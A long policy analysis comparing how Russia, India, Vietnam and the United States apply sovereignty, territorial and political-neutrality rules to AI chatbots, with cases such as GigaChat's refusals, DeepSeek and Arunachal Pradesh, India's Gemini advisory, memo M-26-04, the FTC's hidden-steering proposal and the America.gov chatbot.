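The government can give developers of sovereign and national models financial support, property, guarantees and information. From March 2027, these developers may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) describes the laboratory check as voluntary and reports that a positive finding would also give access to government contracts. CNews noted in *Власти определились, какие ИИ-модели будут считать национальными* (2026) that many companies won't qualify.

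The larger incentive may be the government's power to name cases in which organisations can use only sovereign or national models. The bill's explanatory note mentions "sensitive" areas such as state information systems. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be broader and force the organisations it covers to give up foreign models. Information systems that already use other models on 1 March 2027 are exempt from the restriction until 1 September 2032, provided that they process and store their data in Russia.

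For now, Russia's values check is mostly a condition of purchase and support. A company that makes chatbots for video games could ignore it, but a bank or hospital supplier probably couldn't if the government put banks or hospitals on the list. The check would then be voluntary largely in name, much like China's standard, which is labeled "recommended" in its title.

The law doesn't ban foreign models. But the state has made Western chatbots harder to reach, according to *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), a podcast from the independent Russian outlet Meduza.

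### From the March draft to the final law

The ministry's first draft, then titled "On the Fundamentals of State Regulation of the Spheres of Application of Artificial Intelligence Technologies", was much broader and covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems in general. The ministry published it on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), a summary by the law firm KKMP.

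It also gave separate duties to model developers, system operators, service owners and users. KKMP explains that a company would have become an operator by connecting to someone else's model or adding its own filter or interface, and a service owner as well if it gave outside users access. An online shop with a chatbot could therefore have had two sets of obligations without training a model.

The final law dropped most of this. It covers only large foundation models, places its main duties on developers of the sovereign and national ones, and leaves out the detailed division of liability and the category of "trusted" models. The plans announced in March had also included restrictions on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to protect traditional values. The final law lets the government exclude foreign models only from the areas it reserves for Russian ones. It keeps the values condition only as a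 requirement for a status that companies can decline.

Businesses had good reasons to want these changes, but it is unclear how much their objections contributed. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, an advisory body of legal experts, also criticised the draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Industry's influence is easier to see in the later rules, which the ministry wrote with IT specialists. Parliament had little time to change the bill. It reached the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026), and passed its third reading 13 days later.

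### How GigaChat and Alice AI answer

Russia's two best-known chatbots, GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI, were already avoiding political questions before any laboratory could test them. Anna Ryzhova, a University of Passau researcher who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda, told Meduza that both refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin and won't say whether he is a good leader.

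ChatGPT might avoid that last question too, since many developers train their models not to give opinions on politicians. But the refusals of innocent questions suggest that the companies block the whole subject, perhaps with a filter, instead of judging each answer. Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister at the ministry that drafted the law, has recommended something similar. In April he said that AI should have censorship mechanisms at both the input and the output to block certain questions, according to the Atlantic Council.

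The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* reports that GigaChat and YandexGPT consistently evade questions about the status of Crimea and about war crimes such as those in Bucha, either by suggesting another topic or by replying with neutral phrases. The centre is a Ukrainian advocacy group and doesn't give its questions or the number of trials, so "consistently" is hard to assess. But the pattern fits a 2025 study, cited by the Atlantic Council, that found high levels of refusal in the same two models.

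Refusing to answer protects Sberbank and Yandex from contradicting the government, but it doesn't satisfy everyone in Moscow. Former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of Russia's Human Rights Council have criticised Russian models as too liberal or unpatriotic, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. Nationalists want the models to state categorically that the occupied regions belong to Russia, which the companies have so far avoided by having them refuse.

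The new procedure could settle this disagreement. GigaChat may need few changes to pass if laboratories accept refusals. But if they mark down a model for avoiding the question of Crimea, just as models lose marks under China's standard for refusing too many questions about Chinese history, Sberbank will have a reason to train GigaChat to say that Crimea is Russian.

### Safety, independence and ideology

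In an explanatory note quoted in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government says the law will speed up AI development, make Russia technologically independent, and protect individuals, society and the state. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said it was important "to give Russian AI its own color" to encourage its use in critically important fields.

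Part of this is an ordinary security argument. A ministry that processes its records with a model hosted in California could lose access because of sanctions or expose its data to another government. The ownership and data-centre conditions address those risks without requiring anyone to check the opinions in the model's output.

Putin argued for this at a conference in Moscow on 26 November. He said that a model that has learned foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness, as quoted in *Путин указал на опасность обученной на чужих ценностях ИИ-модели* (2026) in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. He concluded that Russia must set its own standards of safety, quality and behaviour for its models, according to Vesti's *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети* (2026). The Russian word for "safety"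 here, *bezopasnost* (безопасность), also means "security", so it poses the same translation problem as *anquan*.

Putin's premise is reasonable, as the answers on Taiwan show, but it doesn't follow that a state should choose a model's values instead. Some officials have gone well beyond protecting users from foreign influence.

On 2 December, Boris Rapoport, deputy head of the presidential administration's department for monitoring and analysing social processes, told a congress of political consultants that the ideology the state wants to promote "must be in artificial intelligence" and that there were no other options. According to UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Official Says Russian AI Must Carry State Ideology*, a Ukrainian report based on The Moscow Times, he mentioned DeepSeek as a model that openly allows no criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. He also said that 78% of Russians use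 neural networks and that 53% of those users rely on foreign ones, which would mean that about 41% of Russians use foreign models.

Rapoport was not announcing a rule, and his demand that the state understand this "as quickly as possible" implies that he thinks it hasn't yet. Still, his remarks suggest that the values condition is more than a formality attached to an industrial policy.

In *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic*, the critic Varfolomeeva (2026) traces the condition to the protests of 2011–12, after which the Kremlin came to see Western values as a way to destabilise the regime. By 2014, Russia's military doctrine listed information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a military threat. Varfolomeeva was writing in May about the March proposal, and the final law is milder towards foreign models than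 her argument suggests. Her claim that Russia treats values as a security matter is better supported, since the decree that defines those values is presented as national-security planning.

The Atlantic Council is more concerned that developers might obey preemptively. Because the law doesn't list forbidden prompts, developers who want the status may refuse more questions than it requires, leave out disputed facts or adopt official terms. Before the law, Ignatov and Kerimi (2025) predicted in *Russia’s securitised approach to AI sovereignty* that treating AI as a security matter would leave less room for developers outside the state's control. The ownership rules are consistent with that prediction, though they still allow a private Russian owner.

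The national model category doesn't fit easily with the government's own reasoning. In the same speech, Putin warned that a model can pass its preferences through data to another model with a similar architecture, yet a national model can contain foreign components. A Russian company could meet the ownership and data-centre conditions with a model that still answers some questions the way Alibaba trained it to, and only the values check would probably catch that.

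## How do India and Vietnam apply rules on borders and sovereignty to AI?

India and Vietnam both have territorial disputes with China and older laws that protect their own version of the map. Unlike China, neither makes developers test a chatbot's political answers against a question bank. India can apply a criminal law from 1961 and its rules for internet companies to AI. Vietnam has had an AI law since March 2026, but its principles and prohibitions don't mention territory, so any demands about borders have to be based on broad phrases such as "national interests" or on other laws.

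### India's law on maps

Section 2 of India's *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961* creates two offences. A person who questions India's frontiers, in words or images, in a way that is likely to harm "the safety or security of India" faces up to three years in prison, a fine or both. A person who publishes a map of India that differs from those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, faces up to six months in prison, a fine or both. Only the government can bring a case over a map.

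India added the map offence later, through a 1990 amendment. When Home Minister Mufti Mohammad Sayeed presented it to the upper house in December 1989, he argued that a map with incorrect boundaries indirectly questions the country's frontiers, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Criminal Law Amendment (Amending) Bill, 1989* (1989). The offence accordingly requires no proof of harm. A map that shows the line of control in Kashmir as India's border, as some foreign maps do, breaks the law even if it misleads or upsets nobody.

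An AI-generated map could also break India's map law, but a court would first have to decide whether the map had been published, and by whom. The law punishes whoever "publishes" a map, and a chatbot may show its map to only one person. If that person then posts it online, the publisher could be the user, the company that runs the chatbot or the developer of the model. No Indian court appears to have ruled on these questions.

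The law also has little force against developers abroad. Another speaker in the Rajya Sabha (1989) debate warned colleagues not to expect the law to punish foreigners who commit the offence outside India, and recommended diplomacy instead. This helps explain why the government has usually acted against the companies that distribute foreign apps in India.

India's official map is public, so the requirement to follow it is one of the clearest national-interest requirements in any country. But the map changes. In August 2026 India added the standard names of 27 places and features in Arunachal Pradesh, a north-eastern state that China claims and calls Zangnan. *India counters China's renaming game, maps 27 Arunachal sites* (Senjo, 2026) describes the move as a response to China's repeated attempts to rename places there. A model trained before August 2026 may lack the new official names, though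 a missing label alone seems unlikely to lead to a prosecution.

### Rules for internet companies

The government can act faster under the Information Technology Act, 2000, and the IT Rules that accompany it. These apply to "intermediaries", meaning companies such as social networks and app stores that carry other people's content. Section 79 of the Act protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post, as long as it follows the rules.

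Rule 3(1)(b) requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep out content that threatens India's unity, integrity, security or sovereignty, or its friendly relations with other countries. The rule also covers obscenity, content that harms children, and impersonation, so India, like China, puts the interests of the state alongside ordinary online harms.

India's Rule 3(1)(d) requires an intermediary to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice. In February 2026 the deadline fell from 36 hours to three, according to *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Companies don't always meet the deadline. On 23 July 2026 a government cybercrime centre gave Google three hours to disable access to three offline messaging apps, but all three were still in its Play Store on 29 July, according to Outlook Business' *Beyond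 GitHub, Govt Also Directed Google to Take Down Bitchat*.

It isn't clear how these rules apply to a chatbot. The developer's own model writes the answer, so the developer may not be an intermediary. In that case the rules wouldn't bind it, but it couldn't claim the protection of Section 79 either. If it does count as an intermediary, the three-hour deadline is far too short to retrain a model, so the developer would probably add a filter or edit the system prompt instead. The quickest such fix is to make the chatbot refuse the question.

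Section 69A of the Act goes further and lets the government block public access to online content for reasons such as sovereignty, security and public order. Between 29 April and 15 May 2025, during tensions with Pakistan, MeitY ordered Google to remove more than 3,000 apps, reportedly under this section. *MeitY directs Google to remove over 3,000 apps, citing India-Pakistan tensions* (Panchutantra, 2025) lists AI-powered apps among them, along with VPNs, streaming services and Islamic religious apps. Given this mix, the order was probably not a response to any particular AI model's answers.

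### The order against Ablo

The clearest example of the map law being applied online is the removal of Ablo, a video chat app with more than 10,000 downloads on Google Play. According to Telangana Today's *Govt orders Google to remove Chinese app ‘Ablo’* (2025), MeitY and the Survey of India directed Google to remove the app in April 2025 because it contained a map that misrepresented Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh and left out the Lakshadweep islands.

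The Hans India's *Google asked to remove Chinese app for showing wrong India map* describes the legal reasoning in the notice. MeitY first cited the map offence, punishable by up to six months in prison, to show that the content was illegal. It then cited Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, which requires intermediaries to remove illegal content once the government notifies them, and a 2015 Supreme Court judgment on that duty. MeitY claimed in the notice that the map "jeopardises the sovereignty and integrity of India". Google appears to have complied, and the app was also unavailable to Indian users of Apple's App Store.

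The government therefore didn't need to prosecute anybody or reach the developer to get the result it wanted. Officials may also have been wrong about where the developer was based. The notice called Ablo a Chinese app, but Particle News' *India Enforces App Ban Over Misrepresentation of National Borders* attributes it to a Belgian company that the American firm Match Group later acquired.

The same steps would work against a chatbot's mobile app. But an official can compare a faulty map with the Survey's map and attach a screenshot because the map stays the same until somebody changes it, while a chatbot may describe the border correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the next. The government would also need a blocking order for the chatbot's website, and removing the app wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

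### DeepSeek and Arunachal Pradesh

In *Regarding DeepSeek AI Technology*, a speech to the lower house of India's parliament, the opposition member Gowaal Kagada Padavi complained about how DeepSeek's chatbot answered questions about territory. He said it answered in detail that Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh are part of India, but when asked the same about Arunachal Pradesh, it replied, "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let us talk about something else". He said it also answered that Tibet had always been under Chinese control.

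Padavi didn't say how many times anyone had tried the question or in which language. Still, the account is believable, since the Associated Press got a similar refusal from the same chatbot about Tiananmen Square. The chatbot also avoided only the state that China claims, which suggests it wasn't simply being cautious about Indian geography.

Padavi called the refusal disrespectful and asked the foreign ministry to send China a notice. Padavi also called for a ban on the technology and for India to develop its own AI. There is no sign that the government banned DeepSeek on this ground, and a legal case would have been difficult because DeepSeek's chatbot hadn't published a map or asserted that Arunachal Pradesh belongs to China. A prosecutor would have had to argue that a chatbot "questions" India's frontiers when it declines to answer, which is a very strained reading of the word.

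For Padavi, by contrast, the refusal was offensive in itself. Chinese regulators, whose standard requires some refusals, would probably have accepted it.

### Gemini and the 2024 advisory

The other Indian case concerned the prime minister's image, not territory, and had much larger consequences. In February 2024 an X user posted a reply from Google's Gemini chatbot to a question about Narendra Modi. Gemini had replied that some experts considered Modi's policies fascist, and cited the governing party's Hindu nationalism, its suppression of critics and its violence towards religious minorities.

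According to Nover's *A warning from India*, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, replied publicly that Gemini's answer about Modi involved "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) and of several provisions of the criminal code. His post didn't identify those provisions or say which kind of banned content the answer contained. Nover points out that Gemini had only summarised expert opinion. The accusation would be easier to understand if Gemini itself had called Modi a fascist.

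On 1 March MeitY issued an advisory to internet platforms. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) explains that companies needed explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such models as fallible, warn users through a pop-up, and embed metadata in AI-generated content to make it traceable. Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* (2024) links the advisory to the controversy over Gemini's answers.

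If MeitY had enforced the permission requirement, officials could have asked about any political answer before approving a model, even though the advisory didn't list forbidden answers. Companies waiting for permission would have had good reason to make their chatbots answer questions about the prime minister cautiously.

The requirement lasted two weeks. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that no longer required approval. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes the change to ambiguities in the first advisory. The new version kept the disclaimer that a model's output may be unreliable, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. ISAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, interpreted the reversal as a move to self-regulation, in which companies decide how to balance innovation and risk.

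Here is how far each Indian rule has reached, judging by the cases that have become public:

| Rule | What it covers | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 Act, questioning frontiers | Words or images likely to harm India's safety or security | No known case against a chatbot |
| 1961 Act, map offence | Maps that differ from the Survey of India's | Cited against Ablo; no known case against a chatbot |
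| IT Act, Section 79(3)(b) | Removal of illegal content after a government notice | Used to remove Ablo; could remove a chatbot's app |
| IT Rules, Rule 3(1)(b) | Threats to sovereignty and other banned content | A minister publicly accused Gemini of breaking it; no known order |
| IT Act, Section 69A | Blocking for sovereignty, security or public order | Orders covered AI-powered apps, probably not because of their answers |

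### Indian policy since the advisory

India has since paid more attention to AI-generated pictures, video and sound than to chatbots' written answers. An amendment to the IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 introduced duties for "synthetically generated information", and is aimed largely at deepfakes. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026) explains that the definition covers audio and visual content. A written answer about Arunachal Pradesh therefore falls outside the definition.

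According to Mondaq's *Update Overview of the IT Intermediary Amendment Rules 2026*, the amendment also clarifies that references in the IT Rules to information used for unlawful acts normally include synthetic content. A company would therefore find it hard to defend an illegal video by arguing that a machine made it.

In a single document in October 2026, India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting advised television channels to limit AI tools to an assistive role (Sultan, 2026, *MIB cautions TV channels on AI use*) and to use approved maps (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Centre tells TV channels to pick panellists carefully*). A similar advisory for streaming services and news sites followed in early November. It covers nine areas, including AI-generated content (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*).

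These advisories make the broadcaster responsible. If a channel shows an AI-generated map of India, it has to check the border, whatever the model's developer did. The government can enforce this more easily than a rule for developers, since it already regulates the channels and can watch their programmes.

Since November 2025, the Indian government's removals of content under Rule 3(1)(d) have had additional safeguards, which a notice from Digital India, a government programme, describes as making them transparent and proportionate. In December 2026, MeitY advised platforms to share takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the users concerned, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advice doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A, so users may still not learn why the government blocked content on grounds of sovereignty.

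In its *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026), the human rights group Amnesty International asked MeitY to immediately withdraw a second set of proposed changes to the rules.

### What Vietnam's AI Law covers

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. Le and Do observe in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law* that the law sorts AI systems by risk, much like the European Union's AI Act.

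Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, in the English text published by Viet Nam News, uses broad political language. Article 4 requires AI activities to guarantee human rights, privacy, "national interests, public interests and national security", and to comply with the constitution, the law, and Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural values. Article 7 bans the use of AI to commit illegal acts, or to create or spread fake content that could seriously endanger national security, public order or social safety.

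Neither article mentions territory, borders, maps or islands. Elsewhere, the law uses "sovereignty" to mean Vietnam's control over its AI, not to cover what a chatbot says about the sea. Article 5 makes it state policy to ensure "national interests and sovereignty in artificial intelligence", and a later chapter on AI sovereignty deals with infrastructure and technology, according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026).

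Vietnam's AI Law can still apply to depictions of territory through its references to other laws. The constitution describes the country as including its islands, and the 2018 Law on Surveying and Mapping bans publishing maps that misrepresent national sovereignty or borders. Using an AI system to generate such a map for publication could therefore break the mapping law and, as a result, the AI Law's ban on using AI for illegal acts.

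The law's requirements for written answers are less clear. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Hanoi that the Paracel Islands belong to China. China controls the islands, but Vietnam claims them as Hoàng Sa and regards any foreign activity there without its permission as illegal. A government spokesperson repeated this position in August 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam protests China’s illegal reclamation, construction in Hoàng Sa* (2026). An official could easily argue that the chatbot's answer harms national interests. Under Article 7, however, the answer would have to be fake content that could cause serious danger, and one wrong sentence about the Paracels probably doesn't meet that threshold.

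The law also gives officials some discretion in classifying systems. It defines a high-risk system as one that could significantly damage people's lives, health or rights, or "national interests, public interests and national security". Providers classify their own systems, but the authorities can demand a new classification and suspend a system if they find a false declaration. In theory, they could treat a popular chatbot as high-risk if its answers contradict the government's position on sovereignty, though the law's criteria are mainly a system's field of use, its number of users and the size of its effects.

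The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the decree implementing the law also applies to foreign developers and providers. But systems already in operation have 12 to 18 months from March 2026 to comply, depending on the field, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). Chatbots already in use therefore have until at least March 2027, so it's too early to judge how strictly officials will interpret "national interests".

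### Map disputes in Vietnam

Vietnam reacts strongly to maps with the nine-dash line, which China uses to claim most of the South China Sea, including the Paracel and Spratly islands. Anh Quân reported in *Ứng dụng AMap Global hiển thị bản đồ chứa 'đường lưỡi bò'* (September 2026) that the international version of a Chinese map app displayed the line by default. The app was available in Vietnamese, but it had no warning about the line and no way to hide it. The authorities thought the app could spread China's claim whenever someone looked up a place or a route, and Vietnamese users left negative reviews in Apple's App Store.

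A few weeks later, Vietnamese shops removed several Chinese phone brands from display because of a map in a preinstalled weather service. According to Dân trí's *Nguyên nhân nhiều điện thoại Trung Quốc bị đại lý gỡ* (2026), the error came from the service's open map data, so the phone makers hadn't drawn the map themselves. Anh Quân reported in *Các hãng điện thoại Trung Quốc lên tiếng* (2026) that the affected manufacturers said they had dealt with the problem, while Oppo said it wasn't involved.

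Neither dispute was about an AI model's answer, and Vietnam is not known to have taken official action against a chatbot or image generator over the nine-dash line, the Paracels or the Spratlys. The phone dispute is still a warning for developers who use outside data. Many chatbots rely on maps, web pages or models from other companies, and shops could stop selling a manufacturer's products because of a mistake that came from one of these sources. Retailers may also act before any official orders them to, because they don't want to be caught selling the wrong map.

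### What a developer has to do in each country

| | India | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A public official map; much vaguer rules for text | No territorial standard in the AI Law; other laws and official statements fill the gap |
| Penalty | Up to six months in prison for a map and three years for questioning frontiers; removal or blocking of a service | Suspension or recall of a system; other penalties depend on the law it breaks |
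| Before launch | No approval since March 2024; disclaimers about unreliable output | Classify the system; notify the science ministry if it is medium- or high-risk; pass an assessment if it is high-risk |
| After a complaint | If an intermediary, remove illegal content within three hours of a valid order | Explain the system to the authorities and, after a serious incident, fix, suspend or recall it |

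In India, a foreign developer is much more likely to lose access to an app store than to have an employee imprisoned, though the country's penalties look harsher on paper than Vietnam's. Vietnam requires more paperwork in advance. Article 14 also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact in Vietnam, and some need an office or an authorised representative there. This would give the authorities someone to question about a system's answer. India had no such person to question in 1989 and still has none at many foreign developers.

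A company can check a map against the Survey of India's before showing it to Indian users, but neither country has an equivalent reference for written answers. The company could train its model to repeat the government's position, attribute each claim to the country that makes it, or refuse to answer. Attribution is the most informative option, but it is risky because an official may object to any suggestion that the land is in dispute. Neither country is known to limit refusals as China does, so refusing carries little legal risk, even if it annoys members of parliament.

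## Do American and European rules make political demands of models too?

The American government makes political demands mainly of the AI models it buys, and its rules for them don't require a particular answer about a border or a foreign dispute. An executive order from July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A proposal from July 2026 would treat hidden political steering of any commercial chatbot as consumer deception. EU foreign policy affects chatbots mostly through sanctions on Russian state media, which the EU first adopted before ChatGPT existed.

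### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind private companies directly. That December, the White House budget office sent agencies memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out the order's two principles and how agencies should apply them.

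The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find them.

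The exception at the end is fairly broad. A user can still ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and get one. A developer might also qualify for the exception by publishing the guidelines it trains its model to follow, though the memo doesn't explain what counts as "readily accessible".

The word "intentionally" limits the neutrality principle too. Ko found that Nvidia's Bolt leans towards Beijing's position on Taiwan when the question is in Simplified Chinese. If Bolt simply learned that lean from web pages, Nvidia hasn't intentionally encoded a judgement. An agency could still object that the answers aren't truthful.

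M-26-04 covers any language model that a federal department or agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they get under a free, open-source licence, but should check that these models fit the principles before using them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

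### What vendors have to disclose

Agencies judge a model mostly by its paperwork. Vought tells them to request at least four things from every vendor: the policy on acceptable uses, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. If an agency needs more assurance, it can also ask about:

- training that affects how factual the answers are
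- system prompts, especially instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the types of output that filters block
- any training or development outside the United States, including the country
- any changes made to comply with the regulations of another government
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests.

The items on foreign training and foreign regulation are the closest the memo comes to foreign policy. A company that had retrained its model to pass China's refusal test, or added a filter for Indian maps, would have to say so if an agency asked. The wording is "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", so it appears to cover changes made for California or Colorado as well as for China. The memo doesn't disqualify a model because of such changes.

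The memo contains no test question bank and no pass rate. It mentions, as one method, testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester could ask for a poem praising a Republican president and then one praising a Democrat, and see whether the model writes both. Vendors can design such tests themselves, much as Chinese companies write their own question banks, but they don't have to reach a fixed score.

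Agencies have to make the relevant terms "material" to eligibility and payment. If an agency identifies a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract. A vendor is therefore unlikely to lose its contract over a single biased answer if it agrees to fix the problem.

Individual agencies can be stricter. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's purchasing officers, adds a standard clause that contractors must pass on to subcontractors at every level. The letter calls for independent bias tests and monitoring for changes in a model's behaviour. It also directs officers to favour American-developed AI, a preference based on a model's origin rather than its output. For now, it excludes the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's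 national laboratories, because the policy is hard to apply to research.

How far this influences chatbots outside government depends on how companies comply. A developer could change how it trains the model it sells to everybody, and ordinary users would then get the government's version too. Or it could write a separate system prompt for federal customers, which is cheaper and leaves the public product unchanged. M-26-04 allows for this second approach, since it lists customisable instructions among the controls agencies can ask about.

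### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, proposed a policy that would cover chatbots for the general public. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

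Inside Privacy (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington, explains how the FTC applies this to AI. Companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems are meant to give accurate, objective and useful answers, and consumers reasonably believe them. If a company then intentionally designs its system for a different objective without disclosing it, the company may be deceiving its customers. The FTC's examples include changing answers to advance an ideology, respond to political or public pressure, or avoid liability under a state law.

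Errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as an invented court case, don't violate Section 5 on their own, and neither does blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* (2026). A company could still be in trouble if it exaggerated how rarely its model makes mistakes.

A company can also avoid the problem by being open about its aims. In a passage reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC says the company would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested" or would expect. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. So a company could openly sell a conservative or progressive chatbot, but it couldn't market that chatbot as impartial.

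The proposal is also part of a dispute between the federal government and the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) says Colorado's AI law, which could make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes, appears to coerce them into altering their models' output for the state's ideological ends. The FTC argues that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict, though a court could disagree.

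The FTC's two commissioners voted to publish the proposal, and the public could comment until 31 July. At the end of August, the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as proposed, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* points out that even a final statement would be guidance, not a new rule. The FTC would still have to show in each case that a company had misled people.

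### How the American rules differ from China's

| | China's 2025 standard | M-26-04 | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of chatbots for the public in mainland China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that market AI systems |
| Political content | No answers that support separatism or harm the national image | Truthful and neutral answers; no list of positions | No required answers; companies must disclose steering |
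| Test before launch | Question banks with pass rates | None for public launch; agencies review documents before buying | None |
| What a company risks | Failing to file, and so losing access to the market | Losing a federal contract | A deception case |

China's standard almost certainly rules out answering "yes" to "Is Taiwan a country?", but neither M-26-04 nor the FTC proposal prescribes "yes", "no" or "it depends". An American agency might complain that a flat "yes" or "no" leaves out a real dispute, because the truth-seeking principle requires a model to acknowledge contradictory information. Even then, the company could keep selling the model to everyone else, and it never needed the government's approval to launch it.

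Neither American document is therefore a national-interest requirement in the way China's standard is. Both make a political demand, since a federal official has to decide whether an answer is neutral, but that demand concerns how a model handles controversy rather than where a border runs.

### Who decides what counts as bias?

Critics object that a government that judges whether models are neutral also decides what counts as bias. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a joint comment from the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

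The executive order's wording gives this objection some support. The budget office's memo refers only to "ideological dogmas", but the order adds "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), a set of policies that Trump opposes. It doesn't give a conservative example, so an official looking for violations would know to start with DEI.

The FTC's proposal has a similar emphasis. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC said companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC might call such training a distortion, but a developer might see it as a correction. If a model has learned from old hiring records that engineers are men, teaching it otherwise could make its judgements of applicants more accurate.

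Its emphasis on disclosure only partly avoids this problem. In theory, the FTC only has to decide whether a company told its customers what it was doing, not which ideology is right. But it first has to decide that the company has steered the model away from what consumers expect, and there is no unsteered chatbot to compare it with, because post-training makes every commercial model reflect somebody's idea of a good answer. The FTC would have to decide which post-training choices are ordinary product design and which are ideology.

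Critics also point to xAI's Grok. In September 2025 the government approved it for every federal agency despite criticism for ideological bias and a lack of proper safety testing, according to Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025). Public Citizen, an advocacy group, urged the budget office to bar Grok, arguing that it fails the government's own standards of accuracy and neutrality. The approval suggests that a reputation for bias is no obstacle to a federal sale, at least for a company whose owner's politics are closer to the president's. It doesn't show how agencies apply M-26-04, because it came two months after the executive order but before the memo.

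Little early evidence suggested that other developers were adjusting their models to please Washington. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. The models tested dated from around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so the result is limited evidence about the effect of contract terms that agencies started adding in December.

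### The America.gov chatbot

The government's own chatbot was a better test for critics. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about federal services and information. At the launch he also signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026). The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok.

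Within hours of its launch, the America.gov chatbot gave the Associated Press answers that contradicted the president on several subjects (Weissert 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It replied that federal sources don't show that widespread fraud changed the outcome of the 2020 election, that recent global warming is largely due to human emissions, and that the constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War, and M-26-04 uses the new name.

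While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began declining to answer "political questions", including whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next day it replied to AFP that it didn't comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). But it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

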